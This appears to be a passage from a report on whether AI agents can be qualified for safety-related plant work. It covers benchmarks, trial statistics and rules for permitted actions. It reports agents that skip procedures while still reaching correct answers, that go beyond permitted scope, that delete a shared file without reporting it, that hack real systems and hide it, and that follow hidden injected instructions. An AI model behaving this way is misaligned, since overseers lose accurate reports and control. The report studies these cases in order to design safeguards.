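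Later models have done much better. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, cite success rates of 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They ran 15,475 trials of their own on SOP-Bench with four models whose weights anyone can download. One, DeepSeek V3.2, improved from 61% to 83% when they rewrote the procedures to specify the exact tool for each step, the decision thresholds and the exceptions. A worker with skill of the craft would not have needed most of that detail.

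Agents sometimes reached the correct answer without doing the work. In one set of tasks, agents had to verify a business by running prescribed checks. Depending on the model, 31% to 49% of the correct answers came from runs in which the agent had bypassed the procedure. A technician who writes down a pump's vibration without measuring it may also be right, but a supervisor wouldn't accept that as skill.

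Schabert and Peters reduced the problem by releasing each step only after the agent had reported on the previous one, which is continuous use enforced by software. The share of runs that followed the procedure rose from 76–95% to 95–99%. But an agent had to use only half of the expected tools to count as following it. When they required every expected tool, two of the four models did slightly worse with single steps than with the whole procedure.

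Single steps also lowered the accuracy of the three more capable models by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. The loss was much larger in some branching procedures, where an agent needs to look ahead.

### Emergency skill without a checklist

The closest test of skill in the plant sense comes from aviation. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, based on the handbooks of a single-engine Cessna and a twin-engine Piper. The models set switches and read instruments while an imaginary pilot flew the aircraft. They had no checklist, so they had to rely on prior knowledge and the instrument readings.

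A run counted as a success only if the model reached every goal without ever breaking a safety constraint. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest success rate, at 72.6%, and the weakest model had a rate of 12.3%. In two-thirds of the failures across all models, the model achieved the critical results but left something else undone. GPT-5.6-sol broke no safety constraint in 97.3% of its runs, so its failures were mostly incomplete work.

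No pilots took the test, so its results can't be used to compare the models with people. Pilots would also normally have a checklist. In many failed runs, the model lacked knowledge of the particular aircraft and gave a reason that made sense for aircraft in general but conflicted with that aircraft's handbook. After an electrical fire, for example, one model left the standby battery off when the procedure called for restoring power. The mechanics who worked on the cooler at Vogtle had a similar gap in their knowledge.

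### Consistent performance

Supervisors expect a qualified worker to do a routine job properly every time. AI researchers measure this consistency with pass^k, the share of tasks that a model gets right in all of *k* separate runs. The tau-bench tests, in which agents serve simulated customers, helped make this score common.

The table gives three-run results from Yuan and colleagues and from *HealthCraft* (2026), a simulation of emergency medicine. The last column is the single-run rate cubed, the result expected if every task were equally hard and each run failed independently.

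| Test and model | Right in a single run | Right in all three runs | Single-run rate cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit emergencies, GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 38.3% |
| Cockpit emergencies, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Cockpit emergencies, Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 20.4% |
| Emergency medicine, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.8% | 13.8% | 1.5% |
| Emergency medicine, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% |

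Every model's reliability over three runs was lower than its single-run score but higher than the prediction in the last column. Each model nearly always gets some tasks right and others wrong. That is encouraging for qualification, because a plant qualifies workers task by task and could look for the tasks a model has mastered.

The remaining inconsistency is harder to manage. For most of the models in the cockpit tests, more than half the steps left out in failed runs were ones the model had done in another run of the same task. People have such lapses too, which is why pilots use checklists for actions they know by heart.

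Newer models are more consistent, but they still sometimes fail tasks they can do. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on a wide range of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of the general tasks at least once in three tries but only 75.2% every time. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 80.8% and 70.8%. The share solved at least once therefore rose by 10.5 percentage points, while the share solved every time rose by only 4.4.

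### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose an AI system has completed *n* trials without a failure, and each trial was independent of the others. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small failure rates, this gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, a plant can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If one trial fails, the plant needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

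| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

No plant tests people this way. A mechanic who did a job once a week would need 58 years to complete 3,000 trials. On statistics alone, a single successful evaluation only rules out a failure rate above 95%. The plant can still trust the result because its staff know a great deal about people in general. A mechanic who fits one gasket well in front of an evaluator will very probably fit the next one well too, and will still understand what the gasket is for the next day. Nobody has comparable experience with a new AI model, so the trials have to supply much more of the evidence.

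In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) writes that AI engineers may talk of correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. The 94% is illustrative rather than measured, but a system that is wrong 6% of the time would fail about 60,000 times as often as that standard allows.

But one in a million is the wrong target for most of the work that plants leave to skill, and people don't achieve it either. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a worker who correctly checks off a short list omits one step in 1,000. Plants reach much lower failure rates by combining barriers, such as a careful repair followed by a test. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 times and fail independently, both fail once in a million times.

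One failure in 1,000 is therefore a fairer target for an AI system that does a mechanic's job, if the work is tested afterwards as usual. An AI system that was the only protection against an accident would need to meet something like Bye's figure. A system that is right 94% of the time falls far short of both targets.

### Rare plant states

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the trials resemble the work the system will do. Suppose one pump in 10,000 has an unusual cover, and an AI system always fits the gasket wrongly on it. If a plant draws 3,000 test jobs at random, there is a 74% chance that none will involve that cover, and the system could then pass every test without anyone discovering the fault.

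This fault would hardly change the overall failure rate on randomly chosen jobs. But safety equipment exists for unusual conditions, and several of them may occur together in an accident. A system that works on 9,999 ordinary days but fails during a pipe break provides no protection when it is needed, despite its low average failure rate.

Testers can deliberately create the abnormal conditions they know about. They then need enough trials of each condition, because 3,000 successes on normal pumps don't show how the system would handle a warped cover. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of 20 abnormal conditions, they would need about 6,000 more trials without a failure.

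They can't do this for conditions nobody has thought of, and procedure writers face the same limit. Bye proposes confining the system. A controller that holds the level in a tank, for example, has only a few inputs and outputs, so testers can cover most of the conditions it could meet. An agent that reads work orders in ordinary language has far too many possible inputs for that.

Simulated tests also leave out problems that occur in real work. SOP-Bench's tools return answers that its designers prepared in advance, so the agents never have to deal with a slow connection or a changed format. They also don't face the physical problems found in real plants, such as stuck bolts and faded labels.

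### Copies that fail together

Plants often have two or more pumps for the same safety function, so that one can fail without harm. Suppose a plant has two such pumps, each serviced by a different mechanic, and each mechanic makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 jobs. If their mistakes are unrelated, both pumps will be faulty once in a million times. If two copies of the same AI model do the work with the same error rate and always make the same mistakes, both pumps will be faulty once in 1,000 times. If the copies share a tenth of their mistakes, both will be faulty about once in 10,000 times, which is still a hundred times as often as with the mechanics.

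The Claw-Eval results give an idea of how often copies of an AI system fail on the same tasks. The two percentages for Claude Opus 4.8 imply that a single run failed between 14% and 19% of the time, but that when one run failed, another run on the same task also failed between 62% and 72% of the time. This is partly because some tasks are hard, and people might fail together on those too. Even so, a plant that used a second copy to check the first would get much less protection than the single-run failure rate suggests.

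Buying the second model from another company may not be enough. Yuan and colleagues examined the failed runs of four models from three developers and found that in several types of emergency, at least three of the four gave the same kind of mistaken reason. GPT-5.6-sol, which was not one of the four, succeeded in only 40% of its runs on those emergencies, but in 80% on comparison tasks. A likely explanation is that the models had learned from much of the same general material about flying.

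People who train together also share mistakes, as when the maintenance staff at Calvert Cliffs all learned to use plenty of sealant. But mechanics differ in experience, so one of them may eventually question the habit. Bye asks whether AI could bring common causes of failure that nobody has considered. The most obvious possibility is the use of copies of one model, since one bad update could affect every pump at every plant that uses the model.

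### Noticing that something is wrong

A skilled worker is also supposed to recognise when a job has stopped being routine. Some models in the cockpit tests continued after reading a warning. One read an active electrical fire warning and ended the task on its next turn. In another case, the same model treated the warning as left over from a fire that was already out.

In September 2026, Anthropic described a more serious version of this in its assessment of four incidents during security tests. It had told its AI agents that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found that the agents tended to discount signs that their surroundings were real, and that some kept pursuing the task despite the harm they could do.

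When researchers re-ran the most serious incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the agent still kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another agent stopped by itself once it recognised its mistake, but it continued in most re-runs from the same point.

These tests differed greatly from plant work, because the agents had instructions to attack a target. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but the reasoning error could easily matter in a plant. For example, a work order may list a pump as isolated when its gauge still shows pressure. A good mechanic would stop and call the control room, but an agent that favours whichever explanation lets it finish the job might decide that the gauge is broken.

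The incidents also show how a test programme can miss a weakness. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits, and its pre-release checks did not reveal the weakness. In one incident, four separate runs of a model attacked the same wrong target. In a simulated repeat of the worst incident, newer models took seriously harmful action about 30% of the time, down from about 80%. Anthropic still regards building tests that represent how a model will behave in use as an unsolved research problem.

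### Breaking rules to finish the task

An AI system can also know the rule and break it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. All five leading models the institute examined cheated in some of its cyber-security tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked the models about the cheating afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time. The institute treats its figures as minimums because it used another AI model to detect the cheating, and that model may have missed some cases.

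The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and averaging the results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

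The cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists two Anthropic models at 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Models from the same company can differ almost as much. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, cheated in only 8.0% of runs. A plant therefore has to test the exact version it intends to use rather than rely on the maker's name.

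Even the best rate, 8 in 1,000, would be high for a worker on safety-related equipment, but it is uncertain whether that rate would hold in a plant. Cheating on small tasks may point to larger problems where the stakes are higher, as the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, claims. This is plausible, but the tracker measured only small tasks. An agent might cheat less when the danger is obvious, or more when a job is harder to finish honestly.

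Gray Swan also tested whether agents would follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. According to Fakti.bg, such attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against one Google model and 94.3% against one Nvidia model. Mechanics hardly ever face this danger, since they wouldn't open the wrong valve on the basis of a stray sentence in a pump manual.

### The case for qualifying AI systems

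An AI system doesn't get tired, bored or distracted by a phone call, so supporters of AI in plants can argue that this comparison is unfair. Even without these causes of error, the models in the cockpit tests skipped steps they had done in other runs.

A better argument is that a plant can test an AI system far more often than it can test a person. In Schabert and Peters's trials, the smallest model took 17 seconds per task and cost 1.5 cents for each correct answer that it reached by following the procedure. At those rates, 3,000 trials would take about 14 hours and cost less than $50. The plant could repeat them after every software update, but it can't evaluate a mechanic 3,000 times. When the plant finds a fault in the AI system, it can correct every copy at once.

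AI systems also already outperform experts at some tasks. Chess programs did so decades ago, and AI systems now do so in some difficult programming and mathematics work. A rule that software can never be skilled enough to close a valve would therefore make little sense. But high skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at another. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of the equipment tasks in PHMForge but only 24.8% of the medical tasks in HealthCraft.

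The models are also improving quickly, so a plant shouldn't treat any of these scores as a permanent limit. It is reasonable to conclude that an AI system can have qualified skill at a task, but only if someone has tested it thoroughly on that task, however capable it is in general.

### Evidence that would justify qualification

Suppose a plant wants to qualify an AI-controlled robot to replace the gasket on one model of pump, using instructions that give only a part number and a torque. The plant would first have to define the task narrowly, including which gaskets and bolts the robot may handle and what it must never touch. The robot should be physically unable to go beyond those limits, so that the qualification tests cover nearly everything it can do.

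The plant would then set the acceptance criteria and the target failure rate before testing. If it chose one failure in 1,000, the robot would need about 3,000 jobs without a failure on real or closely matched pumps. At one hour per job, ten test rigs could finish in 300 hours. Simulation could add many more trials, but the plant would need to show that simulated joints fail in the same ways as real ones.

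Evaluators should check the record of what the robot did as well as the finished joint. A joint that holds pressure isn't enough if the robot skipped the cleaning or reported a torque it never measured. They should work independently of the developer and test the robot on cases the developer hasn't seen.

A separate set of trials would contain deliberate problems:

- a gasket of the right size but the wrong material
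- a warped cover
- a torque tool that is out of calibration
- a work order that names a different pump from the label
- pressure in a pump that the paperwork lists as isolated

In these trials, the robot succeeds only if it stops and calls a person. If it succeeds in 300 out of 300 trials of each problem, the plant could be confident that it misses that problem less than 1% of the time. The plant should also include cases in which stopping means missing a deadline, because that is when an agent has most to gain from breaking a rule.

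The consequences of a missed error have to be small too. If a leak test after the job catches nine out of ten bad joints, a failure rate of one in 1,000 leaves one undetected bad joint in 10,000. An overtightened bolt may pass the leak test, so the plant would have to check the torque another way. A person, or a system with a different design and training, should service the backup pump.

Even then, the qualification would apply only to the version that passed. Changing the model, its standing instructions or its tools would mean repeating the trials. For the first months in service, a qualified mechanic should inspect each joint before the cover hides it, and the plant should withdraw the qualification if the error rate exceeds the one it accepted.

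Nobody has published evidence of this kind for an AI system doing safety-related maintenance at a nuclear plant. The benchmarks are useful for choosing which models to test, but none is nearly enough to qualify a model for the job.

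## Which AI actions should need a pre-approved procedure

Nobody has yet shown that an AI system can match a qualified worker at safety-related maintenance, but plants can still decide, action by action, what an AI system may do. Suppose a chemical plant connects an AI agent to its alarms, its maintenance system and some of its controls. The agent could do six things:

- summarise alarms
- order an inspection
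- adjust a setpoint (the target value that a controller holds) that has no safety function
- reopen a valve after maintenance
- bypass an interlock, which is a device that blocks an unsafe action, such as starting a pump while its drain is open
- respond to an event that no procedure covers

The plant could restrict the agent to steps people have approved, let it act freely within fixed limits, or trust its trained judgement and prohibit only a few actions.

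### Approved steps only

The strictest approach limits the AI system to carrying out written procedures. Control rooms already have software that works this way. IEEE 1786, an engineering guide to computerised procedures at nuclear plants, describes three types. The simplest shows the text of a procedure on a screen. A more capable type adds live readings and checks whether the conditions for a step are met. The most capable type can also operate equipment and, once an operator authorises it, carry out a series of steps by itself.

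ISA-106 is the International Society of Automation's work on automated procedures for plants that run continuously, such as refineries. It divides each step into a command, an action and a check that the action worked. People or software can do any of the three. For example, when a plant refills a tank, an operator might give the command, the software might open the valve, and the operator might then check the level.

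The plant can therefore choose whether the operator or the software starts, pauses and confirms each part of a procedure. In a cautious arrangement, the operator starts the procedure and the software runs to a hold point, where it waits for the operator's approval to continue. The software also stops automatically if a reading is missing or out of range, and the operator can stop it at any time.

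This approach lets reviewers read everything the AI system will do before it does it. They don't have to predict how a neural network will behave in an untested situation, because neither the network nor a malicious instruction hidden in a pump manual can add a step. But this is true only if separate, ordinary software checks every command against the procedure, since AI agents that have a procedure sometimes skip parts of it.

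An AI system confined this tightly may add little to ordinary automation. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, advises plants to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before they choose AI. The AI system could still help choose the procedure, especially when the evidence includes free text such as a shift log. But if it chooses the wrong procedure, the result can be harmful even when every step is approved and carried out perfectly. A person should therefore confirm the choice of procedure as well as the critical steps.

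### Freedom within a limited envelope

Bye bases his account on the control loop, meaning everything that directly influences the plant's state in real time, including the human operators. Ordinary automation, such as a controller that holds the level in a tank, is at the centre of the loop. He describes a case from the chemical industry in which a conventional controller couldn't do this job, so engineers trained a machine-learning controller, which worked perfectly.

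Bye judges whether a nuclear plant could use such a controller by applying the NRC's three questions about risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Limiting the controller to a few inputs and outputs, and then testing it, answers the first two. Back-up safety systems limit the consequences, and the claim that the plant is safe can then depend on those systems, so the controller doesn't have to be perfect.

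Suppose an AI system may set a tank's level anywhere between 40% and 60%, and may change it by no more than one percentage point a minute. A separate switch shuts off the inflow at 90%. The highest level the AI system can set is 30 points below that. If the upper limit fails but the speed limit holds, the level takes at least half an hour to rise from 60% to 90%, so operators have that long to notice.

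This protection depends on the switch being independent of the AI system. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report by the consultancy DNV for Norway's offshore safety regulator, explains that a barrier can be relied on only if something detects the unsafe state in time, without depending on the system that caused it. An AI system in a situation outside its training may not raise an alarm. A manual override is not independent if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI. A faulty level gauge like the one at Texas City would mislead both an AI controller and a safety switch if both relied on it.

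Norwegian rules separate control from safety functions, so the requirements for control software are not particularly strict. Markussen and colleagues therefore expect AI to enter control functions more easily, and don't expect it in safety functions in the near future. But they suggest that an AI system might eventually trigger a safety function that only people can trigger today. That would be a reasonable exception, because an AI system that can start a shutdown but not prevent one adds a layer of protection. The plant would still have to count false alarms, since every unnecessary shutdown leads to another start-up.

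Confinement is harder to establish for AI systems outside the control loop. Engineers usually have more time to check an AI system's maintenance advice than its control commands, but maintenance can introduce hidden faults that matter only months later. People can also link a system to others after it is in use. For example, software that searches old incident reports poses little danger until somebody connects it to the control room to give operators live advice.

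The envelope approach lets a plant benefit from fast, continuous adjustments without a person approving each one. Bye is more cautious and concludes that plants can't let AI operate in the control loop, or on safety systems, without human oversight and control.

### Trained judgement and a few prohibitions

AI developers can't write a procedure for every request their models will receive. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave. The company accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly may defeat their purpose.

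Anthropic also worries that a model trained to follow a narrow rule might learn something broader from it. For example, a model might be trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person. It might then learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people, and carry that into other work. Similarly, an AI system trained to refer every decision at a plant to a supervisor might learn that avoiding blame matters more than keeping the pump running.

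Anthropic considers firm rules justified when errors would have severe consequences, when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. It absolutely prohibits its models from helping to attack power grids, water systems or critical safety systems, among other things. These reasons support many more rules for an AI working in a nuclear plant than for a general-purpose assistant, because the consequences of errors there can be severe and nobody has yet tested a model's judgement thoroughly enough.

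Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, puts more emphasis on rules. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the company had not yet trained any models on the code and planned to publish a revision later that year to guide development from 2027. The code takes precedence over the policies of the business operating a model, which take precedence over a user's instructions. Models must stay within their authorised scope and respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down.

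If a model can't complete a task without breaking these rules, it must fail the task, according to Tom's Guide's *'People matter more than AI'*. Microsoft wrote the code partly out of concern that AI systems may take dangerous steps to finish their work. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, cited a July incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and sometimes tried to hide what they had done (The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*).

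Microsoft and Anthropic are closer than their general statements suggest. Microsoft also expects its models to use judgement, by weighing how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be. Anthropic also tells Claude that reporting failure is much better than getting round a safeguard. The companies differ more clearly on actions that nobody has mentioned. Microsoft's draft bars a model from expanding its task beyond what people have authorised, whereas Anthropic relies more on the model to work out what people would want.

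Failing a task can itself cause harm. A model that stops halfway through draining a tank may leave the valves in a combination nobody planned. Anthropic similarly says that surgeons should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop in the middle. A plant using Microsoft's rule would need to define safe stopping points for each task.

Supporters of trained judgement can point to the crews that Roth and colleagues studied, most of whom found leaks that their procedures didn't help them find. An AI system limited to written steps could not have done that. But a developer's general principles can't establish which valves matter at a particular plant. A ban on attacking safety systems, for instance, doesn't settle whether an agent may bypass one interlock for a routine test. The plant still has to set its own limits, and a model that stays within its authorised scope can still be unsafe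 if the plant sets that scope badly.

### What official guidance asks for

In December 2025, CISA and its partners, from seven countries in all, published voluntary guidance on using AI in the computers that control physical equipment. They write that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most AI agents, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They expect plants to use such models mostly in business systems, and narrower predictive models closer to the equipment.

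The agencies distinguish between AI systems that make recommendations and those that act. A plant can put recommendations through its existing process for managing changes. For AI systems that directly influence control, CISA advises caution because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Plants should limit such control unless a person is involved, and set thresholds at which they return to a system without AI. They should also write standard operating procedures for all operations, including those involving AI, but the agencies don't specify how detailed the procedures should be.

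The EU's AI Act, which is binding, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The makers of such a system must design it so that people can oversee, override and stop it, and the companies using it must assign competent people to oversee it. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

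The Act's human oversight requirement does not mean that a person must approve every action. Bye asks whether human oversight is possible without human insight, a fair question for any plant that meets the requirement by putting an operator in front of a stop button. According to Markussen and colleagues, insight into the process usually matters more than insight into how the AI works.

The Norwegian report also found that the petroleum industry had no standards or guidelines of its own for using AI safely. It warns that companies are likely to use AI to draft procedures, and that human checks on those drafts may become too weak.

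### Six actions at one plant

None of this guidance specifies which individual actions need a procedure. The plant can decide by considering how serious a mistake would be, whether people could reverse it, how much time they would have to check, how unfamiliar the situation is, and how much it can demonstrate through testing.

| Action | Serious consequence of a mistake | Reversible? | Time to check | Novelty | What tests can demonstrate |
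|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise alarms | Operators miss an urgent alarm | Yes, if the full list stays visible | Seconds in an emergency | Usually low | A lot, using recorded alarms |
| Order an inspection | Wasted work or idle equipment | Yes | Hours or days | Low | A lot, using past orders |
| Adjust a non-safety setpoint | Lost output or a needless shutdown | Yes, within limits | Minutes | Low in the tested range | A lot, if the range is narrow |
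| Reopen a valve after maintenance | A leak or an injury | Not after fluid escapes | Minutes or hours | Depends on the job | Less, because site conditions vary |
| Bypass an interlock | An accident with no automatic protection | Only until something goes wrong | Usually hours | Often high | Little, because bypasses differ |
| Respond to an unforeseen event | Possibly a major accident | Often not | Possibly seconds | Very high | Very little in advance |

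The three approaches would lead to different permissions:

| Action | Approved steps only | Limited envelope | Trained judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise alarms | Allow as advice | Allow | Allow |
| Order an inspection | Allow for listed causes | Allow up to a quota | Allow |
| Adjust a non-safety setpoint | Allow by written steps | Allow within limits | Allow |
| Reopen a valve after maintenance | Allow, with a person's confirmation | Allow only if an independent device prevents harm | Allow if the AI finds that the work is complete |
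| Bypass an interlock | Allow by procedure | Forbid | Depends on the authorisation |
| Respond to an unforeseen event | Stop and call an operator | Stay within limits and rely on safety systems | Act, apart from prohibited actions |

All three approaches allow the AI system to summarise alarms, because a summary is advice. But a summary can still mislead operators who have no time to read anything else, so the full alarm list should stay on screen and the AI system should not be able to hide safety alarms.

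Ordering an inspection is also fairly safe, but cancelling or postponing one is not. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may use AI to justify longer intervals between maintenance jobs or tests, leaving dangerous faults unnoticed for longer. The plant could let the AI system add inspections, up to perhaps five a week to avoid overloading the maintenance team, and require an engineer to approve any delay.

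The approved-steps and envelope approaches differ most on the setpoint. Requiring written steps would lose much of the benefit of the AI system, which is there to find adjustments that nobody specified. For a cooling-water temperature, the plant could instead approve a range of 24 to 28°C and a maximum change of half a degree an hour. Authorised people would still review and approve something before the AI system acts, but it would be these limits rather than the steps. The grid operators' Operating Process similarly leaves the choice of action to the person on duty.

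Reopening the valve is easy, but it needs a procedure because the AI system has to know that the mechanics have finished, closed the pipe and left. The maintenance system may list the job as complete even though somebody has gone back for a forgotten tool. An AI system using its judgement would probably check the records and could still be wrong. The procedure should have a hold point at which a person goes to the valve, confirms that the line is ready and removes the lock. After that, it matters little whether a person or the AI system opens the valve.

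The envelope approach is the strictest about the interlock. It relies on independent protection to justify giving the AI system freedom, so the AI system must never be able to switch that protection off. Under the approved-steps approach, the AI system could bypass an interlock whenever a valid procedure called for it. The case for the envelope approach is stronger here, because a mistake in choosing the procedure would remove the protection against the AI system's other mistakes. The AI system can draft the bypass request, but a person should approve the bypass and carry it out, using controls the AI system can't reach.

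In an unforeseen event, an AI system has no written steps to follow, and nobody has tested its judgement in that situation. The plant can pre-approve a few actions that almost always make things safer, such as stopping a particular feed pump, for any event in which the readings pass a stated limit. For everything else, the AI system should suggest explanations and let the operators decide.

These answers follow from four rules, which the plant should apply in order:

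1. If an action could remove a protection, a person decides on it and carries it out.
2. If it could do serious harm before anyone could stop or reverse it, the AI system follows a pre-approved procedure, and a person confirms the critical step.
3. If people can reverse it, and tests cover the whole range in which the AI system may act, the plant pre-approves the limits and leaves the steps to the AI system.
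4. In all other cases, the AI system only gives advice.

Demonstrated reliability comes third because an error rate doesn't show how much harm each error could do. Suppose the AI system makes a mistake in one action out of 1,000. Adjusting the setpoint every ten minutes would lead to about 53 mistakes a year, all small and reversible. If the system also reopens 200 valves a year, it will make a mistake with a valve only about once every five years, but that mistake could scald a mechanic. Better test results could justify a wider temperature range, but they should not remove the check at the valve, because the AI system would still need it to find out whether anyone is standing there.

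### When people approve everything

The second rule depends on a person's confirmation, which is of little use if the person confirms everything. According to an article on EngX, an online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, approvals become routine when every action requires one, and this creates a risk of its own. The article is a practitioner's opinion and gives no data, but other evidence supports the claim.

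In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that told them when something needed attention. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, whereas students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. Trained operators have more knowledge and more at stake, so their error rates may be much lower, but the experiment shows that people can stop checking even when the correct information is in front of them.

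Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of its coding agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. But it does mean that they rarely had a reason to refuse, and people in that position tend to stop reading closely.

At the chemical plant, an operator who had to approve every setpoint change would see 144 requests a day and, at 30 seconds each, spend 72 minutes on them. If one request in 1,000 were wrong, the operator would have to catch about one bad request a week. This is a strong reason to approve the limits once and let ordinary software enforce them. Reopening 200 valves a year requires only about four confirmations a week, few enough for someone to take each one seriously.

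EngX recommends giving the approver a short summary of the proposed action, the main inputs, the reason, what happens next and how to undo the action. That helps people decide quickly, but a summary written by the AI system may repeat the system's mistakes. For the valve, the person should have to look at the lock and the pipe rather than click a button on a screen that shows only the AI system's account of them.

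The problem may grow as AI systems improve. Markussen and colleagues cite research showing that people become less able to understand and monitor a system as it becomes more capable and complex. Operators who only watch may also lose the skill to take over. Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea: giving operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert. This would be dangerous on a live plant, but managers could safely add known bad requests to simulator exercises. If an operator approved eight of 20 bad requests, managers would know that they could not count on the operator's confirmation as a barrier.

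### When the procedure is wrong

An AI system that must follow its procedure may do harm in situations where an expert would depart from the procedure. In Roth and colleagues' simulated loss of water supply, an AI system that followed the procedure exactly would have cut off the water again, a mistake most crews avoided. On Flight 1549, it would have started the auxiliary power unit much later than the crew did.

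These cases show that strict compliance can do harm, but not that an AI system would recognise when to depart from a procedure. The operators at Texas City also thought they had a good reason to overfill the tower, and some AI agents break rules simply to finish a task. An observer may not be able to tell an expert departure from a rationalised shortcut until the result is known.

How often the procedure is wrong also matters. Suppose one run in 1,000 includes a harmful step, and an AI system objects in 90% of those runs and in 1% of the sound ones. In 100,000 runs, it would object correctly 90 times and wrongly 999 times. If it acted on its objections, it would make about 11 unjustified departures from the procedure for each justified one. CISA likewise advises plants to compare an AI system's false positives with how often real problems occur.

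If the AI system stops and asks instead, most of the 999 wrong objections only delay the work, and people can still act on the 90 correct ones. The plant should therefore give the AI system a broad right to stop and object, but let only a person with the right authority approve a departure from the procedure, as the nuclear rules do in an emergency. The procedure should mark the steps where stopping is unsafe and name the person who takes over there.

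This arrangement fails when there is no time to ask. A fixed safety system can cover some of those cases if its designers foresaw the danger. In the rest, the plant accepts that the AI system will sometimes follow a harmful step or do nothing when it could have helped. Accepting this is right as long as unjustified departures would greatly outnumber justified ones. If wrong objections fell from 1 in 100 sound runs to 1 in 100,000, the same AI system would make about 90 justified departures for each unjustified one, and holding it to the procedure would be much harder to defend. A plant could measure how often the AI system objects to sound procedures and to faulty ones by mixing in deliberately faulty procedures in a simulator.
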